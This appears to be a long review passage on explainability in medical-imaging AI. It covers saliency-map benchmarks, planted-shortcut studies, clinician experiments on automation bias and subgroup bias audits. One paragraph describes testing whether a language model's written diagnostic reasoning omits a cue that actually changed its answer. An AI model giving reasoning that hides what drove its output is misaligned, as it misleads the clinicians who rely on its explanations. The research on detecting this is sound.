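The team used two measures. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. The hit rate, a more lenient measure, is how often the brightest point of the heatmap, or the single point a radiologist chose, falls inside the reference outline.

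Of the seven saliency methods tested, Grad-CAM generally did best. Its hit rate was significantly below the radiologists' for seven of the ten findings and above it for none. Its IoU was lower for five and higher for two. The network detected tubes, pacemakers and other support devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the heatmap landed on the device only 36% of the time, against more than 90% for the radiologists. Small findings and those with complicated shapes were generally the hardest to localize, and Saporta and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid is the cause.

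A poor score can have more than one cause. The heatmap may correctly show that the network relies on the wrong thing, which is the kind of fault people hope heatmaps will reveal. The network may instead be sound and the heatmap wrong, in which case a developer who trusted the heatmap would discard a good model. It is also possible that both are wrong. The benchmark cannot distinguish these cases, and Saporta and colleagues conclude that nobody should use saliency maps to judge whether a model locates disease properly.

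In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether saliency maps can warn that a particular alert is wrong, which is closer to what a hospital needs. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then ran both networks on new images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the alerts were false, depending on the network and the site.

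They scored each heatmap by how strongly it concentrated on the chest rather than the shoulders, the background or the edge of the film. If heatmaps expose errors, correct alerts should score higher than false ones. For the convolutional network at NIH, the heatmap score separated the two with an AUC of 0.484, no better than guessing. The network's confidence, measured by how far its score lay from the alert threshold, had an AUC of 0.646. Adding the heatmap score to an error detector based on confidence never improved its AUC by more than about 0.01.

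In Hanoi, the addition made the convolutional network's error detector worse. The detector had learned to treat concentration as a sign of a false alert because more concentrated heatmaps went with slightly more errors at NIH, but in Hanoi they went with fewer. Of the network's alerts in Hanoi, 57% were false. Keeping only the more confident half of the alerts reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50%.

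Both networks' Grad-CAM maps had passed the randomisation check, with almost no correlation between the maps before and after scrambling. The maps therefore depended on what the networks had learned, but they were still not useful for catching mistakes. Chapagai and colleagues reason that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for a disease, which lies in the chest just as it does for a true alarm.

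Their score is coarse, though, because a heatmap that highlights the wrong lung would still count as concentrated on the chest. A radiologist might notice the difference. On the Stanford images that Saporta and colleagues used, the brightest point of the convolutional network's heatmap fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings and the transformer's for 38.1%, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. A reader who distrusted every badly placed heatmap would therefore reject many correct alerts.

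### Planting a shortcut

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to have a fault they had chosen. In one task, the network estimated a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray. The researchers pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the training images of children before puberty, and the network learned to use the tag as a shortcut. In other versions, the shortcut was stripes or a blurred background. They repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

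To confirm that a network relied on the tag, the researchers added the tag to images the network had placed in other classes and counted how often the answer switched to "pre-puberty". They called a network faulty if the answer switched more than 85% of the time. In the clean comparison networks, it switched less than 10% of the time.

They then compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the figures for the hand X-rays and the tag. SmoothGrad, one of the methods listed, averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image.

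| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, against a map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network on tagged images, against a map showing only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty network against clean network, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

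When the image contained the tag, the clean network's maps highlighted it almost as clearly as the faulty network's maps did, although the clean network did not use the tag. A highlighted hospital tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it.

The last row of the table represents an engineer who does not suspect the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not alert this engineer. Their results are more mixed, because for three of the four methods the two networks' maps were only weakly similar. Still, the maps cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image, and a manufacturer would rarely have a clean copy of its network for comparison. With the blurred background, the saliency methods were unreliable even for someone who knew what to look for.

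Concept activation vectors did better when the researchers supplied "tag" or "stripes" as a concept to test. The method then flagged the faulty network but not the clean one, though it missed the blur. When the researchers supplied only ordinary clinical concepts, the results for faulty and clean networks were statistically indistinguishable. They also tried influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a given output. For a tagged image, more of the top-ranked training images were tagged if the network was faulty, but someone had to think of choosing a tagged image.

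The same team asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team warned some of them about possible shortcuts. Without the warning, people who saw no explanation gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4. Those who saw any of the three kinds of explanation gave it 3, so the explanations made people less favorable but did not lead them to reject it. With the warning, only the group using concept activation vectors gave a lower median rating, 2. None of this work involved clinicians or medical images.

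*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied to *Post hoc Explanations* within the year. It argues that some post hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a scoring method for comparing different types of explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues determined which networks counted as faulty by adding the tag and checking how each network answered. This direct test was more dependable than any of the explanations, but someone has to suspect the tag before they can use it. The planted shortcuts were also unusually strong, and a network that relied only partly on a tag would probably be harder to catch.

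### Sparse autoencoders and written reasoning

Randomisation checks also apply to mechanistic interpretability. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Researchers often grade an autoencoder by having another model describe each feature in words, then testing how well the description predicts when the feature is active. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from trained ones. A high score therefore does not prove that the features represent anything the model learned.

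Other measures better distinguish trained models from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, found that autoencoders from a trained language model clearly beat those from a model with random weights on most measures that use labelled data. A simple classifier identified labels with 94% accuracy from a trained model's internal activity and 84% accuracy from a random model's. Random weights scramble the input but leave much of its information recoverable, which may help explain why random models do so well.

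These results affect how to interpret the medical work of Wesp and colleagues, who used a similar test for their features from CT and MRI images. They also report that reconstructions from the sparse features accounted for up to 94% of the variance in the original activity, and that ten features retained up to 87.8% of the performance on their anatomical tasks. Both figures measure how much information the features preserve. Running the same tests on the image networks with random weights would show how much of that success comes from training.

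A planted shortcut would be a harder test. Researchers could train a network to rely on a hospital tag, look for a feature that responds to the tag, and switch that feature off to see whether the false answers stop. The test would be especially valuable if the person examining the features did not know about the tag. Researchers are already extending this kind of feature search from image networks to models that write text, as in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025).

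Models that write text can also explain their outputs in words. A system might report a suspected pneumonia and add that the lower left lung looks cloudy. This is easier to understand than a heatmap, but the same network generates both the diagnosis and the reasons, and nothing guarantees that the stated reasons are what determined the diagnosis. A radiologist who sees the cloudiness has confirmed that the statement is true of the patient, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that the model relied on the cloudiness.

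The method for testing fidelity is easy to apply to written reasoning. A researcher adds a cue that should not matter, such as a note that a colleague suspects pneumonia, and finds the cases in which it changes the diagnosis. If the written reasoning in those cases mentions only the lung, it has left out something that affected the answer. Chapagai and colleagues also want a test of whether written explanations can be used to detect errors at a new hospital better than the model's confidence can.

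### The framework from FDA scientists

In June 2025, four FDA scientists proposed a common way to run and report tests like these. Their paper, *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), grades an explanation method on consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order.

The researchers tried out the first three criteria on 150 mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. The images were computer-generated, so the exact location of each lesion was known. The researchers compared two kinds of heatmap for the same lesion detector. Eigen-CAM shows the dominant pattern in the network's feature maps, while Ablation-CAM switches off parts of the network one at a time and measures the effect on the output.

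Consistency means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Testers measure it by adding noise, rotating the image or lowering the simulated X-ray dose, then comparing the new heatmap with the original. In the mammography example, the heatmaps varied noticeably with dose and rotation even though the detector's accuracy held steady.

To assess plausibility, the tester measures how much the heatmap overlaps with the known lesion or an expert's outline of it. Ablation-CAM scored much higher than Eigen-CAM on this test. Lago and colleagues suggest that tracking radiologists' eye movements could extend the test to the surrounding tissue, which radiologists also use as a clue.

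The randomisation check is one of several tests of fidelity. Another applies the explanation method to a readable model, such as a decision tree, and compares the explanation with the model's actual rules. Deletion tests remove the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. Ablation-CAM again performed best in these tests.

Deletion tests and similar tests can produce strange rankings. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* describes one on chest X-rays in which the network receives only the fraction of the image that a heatmap ranks highest. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for a random mask. Either Grad-CAM was worse than a random mask at finding the pixels that mattered, or the network responded unpredictably to images with large parts missing. The ranking also conflicted with the paper's other measure and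 with visual inspection, and the paper advises caution in using the test.

The results go on a scorecard. Its descriptive half states the explanation method and software, the intended users and task, known limitations and failures, and how the developer validated the method. Its quantitative half reports the scores on the criteria. Lago and colleagues set no pass marks, because they think each application needs its own.

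Lago and colleagues want a method to pass tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity before any clinician spends time on it, but this order is open to objection. If a network relies on a shortcut, such as a letter in the corner of the scan, a faithful heatmap will fail on plausibility. They acknowledge this and recommend judging plausibility and fidelity independently. A developer who still rejected every implausible heatmap could discard those that reveal the network's defect and keep misleading ones.

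### Changing the heatmap method after clearance

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that a claim about stable explanations means little unless it specifies the method that produced them. They base this on an experiment with three networks that sort chest X-rays into five categories. They saved each network before and after fine-tuning (further training that adjusts more of the layers), then measured how much the heatmaps from the two versions overlapped, using only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

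After fine-tuning, all three networks had AUCs above 0.99. With a heatmap method called LayerCAM, InceptionV3 looked the most stable, with an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.78 against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, DenseNet201 had the highest average IoU, at 0.69 against 0.64 for InceptionV3. ResNet50V2 had the lowest with both methods. The choice of method mattered most for images of COVID-19, where InceptionV3's IoU was 0.72 with one method and 0.40 with the other.

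"Stability" here differs from the consistency that Lago and colleagues measure, because the network changes while the image stays the same. Low overlap is not necessarily a fault, since fine-tuning alters a network and a faithful heatmap should reflect that. The experiment shows that testing one method's heatmaps cannot replace testing another's, even on the same network. It covers only two closely related methods, however, so it cannot establish how common such reversals are.

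Suppose a manufacturer gets clearance for a product that displays Grad-CAM heatmaps and later switches to LayerCAM without changing the network. The product's sensitivity and false-alarm rate stay the same, but the doctor sees heatmaps that no reviewer has examined. Elangovan and Ting want manufacturers to name the heatmap method in their submissions and to validate again if they change it. They also want postmarket surveillance to check that the method in use is the one the regulator reviewed.

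### Usefulness

Testing the last criterion in the FDA scientists' framework requires human participants. Lago and colleagues propose having medical professionals do the same task with and without the explanation, and measuring whether it makes them more accurate or faster. Their mammography example does not include such a test, and Chapagai and colleagues did not show their heatmaps to radiologists either.

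Laboratory scores do not reliably predict an explanation's effect in practice, because that depends on what the reader does with it. A coarse heatmap with a poor IoU might still save time by sending a radiologist to the correct side of the head. A precise and faithful heatmap might make a false alarm more convincing, if the network misclassified a harmless calcification as blood and the heatmap marked it accurately. A reader in a hurry may not look at the heatmap. More detail can also slow readers down. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people shown an elaborate diagram of a network's evidence took 140% longer to answer questions, while ordinary heatmaps did not slow them down.

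## Experiments with clinicians who use AI explanations

The usual reason for requiring explanations is that they might help a doctor notice when a model is wrong. To test this, researchers have to show clinicians some wrong answers from the model. They also have to show the model's answers without explanations, to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer. A particular worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it. Explanations could weaken or strengthen this tendency.

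### Heatmaps from a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran the best-known experiment of this kind, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

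Each participant read nine short case descriptions (vignettes) about patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two vignettes included no model output, to measure the clinicians' own accuracy. In others, participants also saw a model's rating for each disease, and the explanation was a heatmap over the chest X-ray.

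Some of the models were reasonably accurate, but the researchers had trained others to be biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density. Another model was biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight people, and Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that its heatmap highlighted body fat. This was an easier test than a hospital might face, because these heatmaps showed the fault and heatmaps do not always reveal a shortcut.

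McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, gives the change from baseline for each condition:

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | – |
| Sound model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Sound model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 |

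The heatmaps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased model, though this could be due to chance. With the sound model, the heatmaps raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. If clinicians had been using the heatmaps to tell good predictions from bad ones, the benefit should have been much larger with the biased model than with the sound one.

One possible reason is that the participants were not looking for this kind of fault. Nearly 67% did not know that a model could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. Heatmaps also require interpretation. Someone who sees a highlight over the ribs has to work out that faint bones indicate old age, and that the model is treating old age as evidence of pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that more training, or explanations in words, might work better.

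### Boxes, typical images and written reasoning

Explanations can also change how doctors use advice without the doctors noticing. In 2022, a group of radiologists and computer scientists gave 220 American physicians eight chest X-rays each, with advice from a simulated AI assistant. Radiologists had prepared the advice and the explanations. For each physician, the assistant was right about six cases and wrong about two, chosen at random. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the advice, while others saw a typical image of the suggested disease to compare with the patient's X-ray.

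When the advice was correct, physicians with boxes reached the right diagnosis in 92.8% of cases, compared with 85.3% for those with typical images. When the advice was wrong, the figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, too close to show that either format was safer. Physicians with boxes accepted the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong, but they did not rate it clearly more useful or report clearly more confidence in their diagnoses. Every physician saw an explanation, so the experiment does not show whether either format was better than none.

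A more recent experiment did include bare answers, and its results look more favourable to explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

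Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval for the 7.2-point advantage runs from 0.3 to 14.2. Part of this advantage may come from better answers, because GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 15 when it did not. One extra correct answer in 20 could raise a radiologist's accuracy by up to five points.

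Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the answer and explanation were correct (p = 0.016). But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, a difference that was not significant. This comparison leaves out the cases where the format changed GPT-4's answer, so it is less likely to detect a benefit.

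The paper concludes that written reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but its figures for wrong answers offer little support for this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the bare output. With the ranked list, they adopted the wrong top suggestion in 80.0% of such cases. The errors did not occur on exactly the same cases in each format, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. They suggest that a list of alternatives can make over-reliance worse.

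### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, define trust as an attitude towards the model and reliance as the extent to which the model influences what someone does. They call reliance appropriate when someone uses the model's answer where it is better than their own and ignores it where it is worse. Relying more on a model improves accuracy only when the model is better than the person.

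They tested this with nine sonographers and one junior obstetric doctor, who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each participant judged 65 images alone, then with the model's estimates, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations showed which parts of earlier images the new one resembled. To measure reliance, the researchers used the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

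The average weight participants gave the model's prediction was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. A weight of 0.65 means that a participant who first estimates 200 days, then sees the model's prediction of 220, settles on 213.

The model's estimates reduced the participants' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3, which was not a significant improvement. Participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates, but their trust in the model did not rise and may have fallen. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by relying on it more. The effect of explanations varied widely between participants. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after seeing explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Neither experience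 nor prior opinions about AI predicted who would benefit.

Clinicians' trust did rise in a larger experiment on skin lesions. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues built a model that first looks for features dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two of these features, and its explanation names and outlines them. The 116 clinicians used the model's diagnoses first without these explanations and then with them.

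The clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 72.3% without explanations and 73.2% with them (p = 0.34). Confidence and trust rose significantly, though the average scores rose only from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from about 6.7 to 7.0 for trust. Chanda and colleagues report increases of 12% and 18%, but they averaged the percentage change for each image, and low starting scores can inflate that average.

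Agreement with the model increased too, from 77.1% to 79.5%. On images the model got wrong, it rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Clinicians trusted the model slightly more when its explanations resembled their own, but their trust was about the same whether the display showed that the model was uncertain (6.96) or confident (6.95).

The same group later obtained a better result for accuracy in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). Seventy-six dermatologists each judged 16 images, and their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% without explanations to 82.7% with them (p = 0.013). The model was more accurate than its predecessor, and the display showed only the explanation with the highest confidence, which may have made it easier to use. But the dermatologists judged the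 same images first without and then with explanations, and no control group judged them twice without explanations. The improvement amounts to less than half an image per person, and a second look could account for some of it.

A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports more favourable results. Explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. However, the review counts positive results without pooling effect sizes. Some of the improvements also combine the benefit of the AI's answer with that of its explanation. In one study, for example, brain surgeons' diagnostic accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included heatmaps.

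Another 2026 review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, describes an experiment in which explanations did help clinicians both accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. However, in three of the 11 studies where the review found well-matched trust, clinicians sometimes relied too heavily on the AI or used it to confirm what they already believed, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

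The mistakes an explanation can expose may depend on what it shows. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) describes radiologists using a system that assigns cancer stages. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions but not how the system used those lesions to determine the stage. The radiologists most trusted another type because it followed clinical reasoning, but it took more mental effort to read.

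### The pilot study for the British regulator

The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), brought together regulators, clinicians and data scientists to examine AI explanations. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar et al., 2025) describes the group's four workshops and a small experiment whose results the group discussed.

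The data scientists trained three models to predict heart attacks from the records of 10,000 artificial patients. The neural network, the only one the team treated as a black box, had the lowest AUC, at 0.80. Logistic regression, the simplest model, reached 0.90, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.96. The regulators in the group said they would prefer simpler models where performance was comparable.

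The group then looked at explanations of individual predictions. The network predicted with 97% confidence that one patient was at high risk, and LIME attributed this to age, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease, a past stroke and high weight. The reasons were medically sensible, but the prediction was wrong. The data scientists considered the LIME charts simple, while the clinicians found them hard to read and too slow for everyday work. A counterfactual display for another patient included being younger among its recommended changes.

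Eight clinicians from outside the group assessed ten artificial patients, five at high risk and five at low risk. The network had misclassified one patient in each set. The clinicians first gave their own diagnosis and then saw the network's answer, its confidence and the explanations. Before seeing the network's output, a majority correctly identified all five high-risk patients but only one of the low-risk patients.

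The network's diagnosis differed from the clinicians' for six patients. In five cases, the clinicians changed theirs to match. This improved their accuracy overall, especially for low-risk patients. But they also abandoned a correct diagnosis of a high-risk patient because the network's was wrong. The network had given more weight to the absence of angina, irregular heartbeat and kidney disease than to the diabetes and other risk factors that clinicians noticed. The regulators saw the change as a sign of automation bias or poorly calibrated trust.

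All the clinicians said the explanations increased their confidence. But none of them saw the network's answer without explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations caused the changes. It is also too small to estimate how often clinicians make such a mistake. The individual case is still informative for a regulator because it shows how a medically reasonable explanation can accompany a dangerous answer and fail to stop clinicians from accepting it.

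### Validation instead of explanation

If explanations do not reliably expose mistakes, regulators could put more weight on testing, as Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021. A doctor who sees a highlighted region still has to guess what the model found there, and is likely to assume it was whatever the doctor would have looked for. Validation avoids that guess by measuring how often the model is right, both on data from the hospitals that supplied its training cases and from elsewhere. Nicolson and colleagues quote the argument that validation is "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability".

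The philosopher Alex London made a related argument in 2019. Medicine often depends on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and this was justified because they had evidence that it worked. On this view, evidence of a model's accuracy can likewise justify using it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the debate, includes a similar argument that clinicians do not need a detailed explanation of each output if they are satisfied that the technology is accurate and reliable.

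The comparison with drugs is weak because a tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital, while a model's accuracy can change with a new scanner or a different mix of patients. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that treated a visit from a priest as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. If a hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits, the predictions could become wrong, even though the model had been accurate in earlier tests. Someone who knew that the model relied on these visits could anticipate the problem.

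Critics also point out that validation describes groups of patients, while a doctor has to decide about one patient, who may have a rare combination of conditions that was absent from the test data. McCradden (2021) argues in *When is accuracy off-target?* that even a very accurate model will sometimes be wrong, so clinicians have to be able to recognise and reject incorrect predictions.

This is a good reason to want help with unusual cases, but it does not show that current explanations provide it. Jabbour's heatmaps marked irrelevant features, and most of the harm remained. A subgroup audit comparing the pneumonia model's false alarms in patients over and under 80 could have exposed its bias before any clinician used it. The explanation that helped with the priest's visits was one developers could examine before deployment, with time to investigate, whereas a doctor may have only a few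 seconds to judge a heatmap.

A model could instead warn clinicians when its prediction is uncertain. This would address unusual cases more directly, provided the warnings were reliable and clinicians acted on them. However, the MHRA group's example of a false alarm made with 97% confidence shows that such warnings can be unreliable, and the dermatologists' unchanged trust suggests that clinicians may not act on them.

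The other main reply to Ghassemi is that clinicians remain responsible for the diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues argue that clinicians will reasonably hesitate to use a system whose reasoning they cannot follow. A patient who asks why a doctor ordered surgery deserves a better answer than the software's overall accuracy. Under US rules on some decision-support software, it also matters whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation.

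A doctor can sometimes justify a decision without knowing how the model reached its output. A radiologist alerted to a possible bleed can look at the scan and cite the bleed, whatever caused the alert. This is harder when a model predicts something no doctor can yet observe, such as a patient's risk of a heart attack next year. The doctor then has to rely on the model's track record in similar patients or on an explanation of how it reached its score. A plausible explanation that doesn't match how the model produced the score would give the patient a false reason, so the need to justify individual decisions is also an argument for testing the fidelity of explanations.

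### From vignettes to hospital wards

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignettes and stored images, which leave out much of a clinician's work. A participant who doubts the model usually cannot examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might catch a mistake. No one is harmed if the participant accepts the advice without thinking. Errors could therefore be more common in experiments than in practice.

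Other differences from clinical practice could make experimental results too reassuring. The simulated assistant for chest X-rays was wrong about one case in four, and the neural network in the MHRA pilot about one patient in five, whereas JLK's bleed detector was wrong about nine scans in 376 in JLK's own test. A clinician who has seen hundreds of correct answers in a row may stop checking them carefully, which an hour-long experiment would not reveal. The mix of patients also differed in the 2025 melanoma experiment, where half the lesions were cancerous. Chanda and colleagues note that most lesions in real clinics are clearly benign.

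A hospital trial could address these problems by using one model throughout, randomly showing or hiding its explanations, and counting missed diagnoses and unnecessary treatment. None of the experiments described here did this. The trial would have to be large, because the cases that matter most are those the model gets wrong. At the miss rate in JLK's test, the software would miss only about 27 of 1,000 patients with bleeds, and those 27 would be divided between the two groups.

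## Audits that look for bias and shortcuts in trained models

An auditor can find out which patients a model fails by running it on cases with known diagnoses and recording its answers, without knowing how it works. The auditor can compare error rates between groups of patients, test the model at a hospital that supplied none of its training data, or alter the inputs and see whether the answers change. Auditors mostly use explanation methods afterward, to look for the cause, although one audit of skin-lesion classifiers used them to find the problem itself.

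### Comparing error rates between groups

Suppose a test set contains 200 patients with a disease, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. A network detects the disease in 90 patients in group A and 75 in group B. Its overall sensitivity is 165 out of 200, or 82.5%. That figure alone does not show that the network missed 10 patients in group A and 25 in group B.

The 75% is an estimate from a sample, so the auditor also needs to know how far off it could be. A common approximation for the 95% margin of error is:

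margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of diseased patients in the group. For group B the margin is about 8.5 percentage points, so the range is 66.5% to 83.5%. If the group had only 20 diseased patients and the network detected 15 of them, the sensitivity would still be 75%, but the margin would be about 19 points and the range 56% to 94%. The auditor could no longer tell whether the network was less sensitive for group B than for group A. The overall sensitivity would also rise to 87.5% (105 out of 120), because group B, which has the higher miss rate, would make up a smaller share of the diseased patients.

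Reducing the margin to five points would take about 290 diseased patients in group B alone. If 1% of patients have the disease, that means sampling about 29,000 patients from the group.

Research datasets of chest X-rays are large enough for this kind of comparison. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on each of three public collections and on all three combined, which together hold 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a disease whom the network labelled as having "no finding". In the worked example, this rate is 10% for group A and 25% for group B.

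In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this by comparing outcomes, without an explanation method.

The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the networks were biased towards labelling these patients healthy. If the networks had simply been worse at reading their X-rays, both kinds of error should have increased. A manufacturer could try to correct this by setting a lower alert threshold for these groups, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that the right threshold is hard to estimate for a small group, that the number of thresholds multiplies with each added characteristic, and that racial categories have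 unclear boundaries.

Which group appears worse off also depends on the measure. Among patients the networks called healthy, the share who were ill tended to be lower for women and younger people, the reverse of the pattern for underdiagnosis. This is because illness is rarer in the young. If 100 of 1,000 young patients are ill and a network misses 25% of them but raises no false alarms, it clears 925 people, of whom 2.7% are ill. If 500 of 1,000 older patients are ill and the network misses only 10% of them, again with no false alarms, it clears 550 people, of whom 9.1% are ill. The underdiagnosis rate matters more for triage software, where a wrongly cleared patient waits longer for a doctor.

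The results differed in the NIH collection, where men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. The over-80 group was very small, with only 37 "no finding" images in the test set, and the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses its institutes are studying.

A more basic weakness is that software extracted most diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. If radiologists overlook disease more often in some patients, a network can learn to do the same, and an audit based on the same reports will count its misses as correct answers. The true gaps could therefore be larger than measured.

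Newer and larger models have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a 2025 audit, examined models that are trained on images and text together and can perform many tasks. It also compared outcomes, and found that underdiagnosis rates on MIMIC differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group had more than 25,000 images, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

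### Testing at another hospital

A network can learn facts about the hospitals that supplied its training data and use them to do well on new patients from those hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied this with 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the NIH and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

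A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on images from Mount Sinai alone (0.805) and NIH alone (0.733). The combined AUC can exceed both because AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In roughly three-quarters of the pairs in the combined test set, the patient with pneumonia was from Mount Sinai and the patient without it was from NIH, so the network can rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

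Zech and colleagues then trained a second network to identify the hospital each image came from. It misclassified only 12 of 22,062 images from NIH and 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai.

To test whether neural networks that detect pneumonia rely on differences between hospitals, researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

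| Pneumonia rate in training data (Mount Sinai, NIH) | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9%, 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5%, 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1%, 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1%, 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

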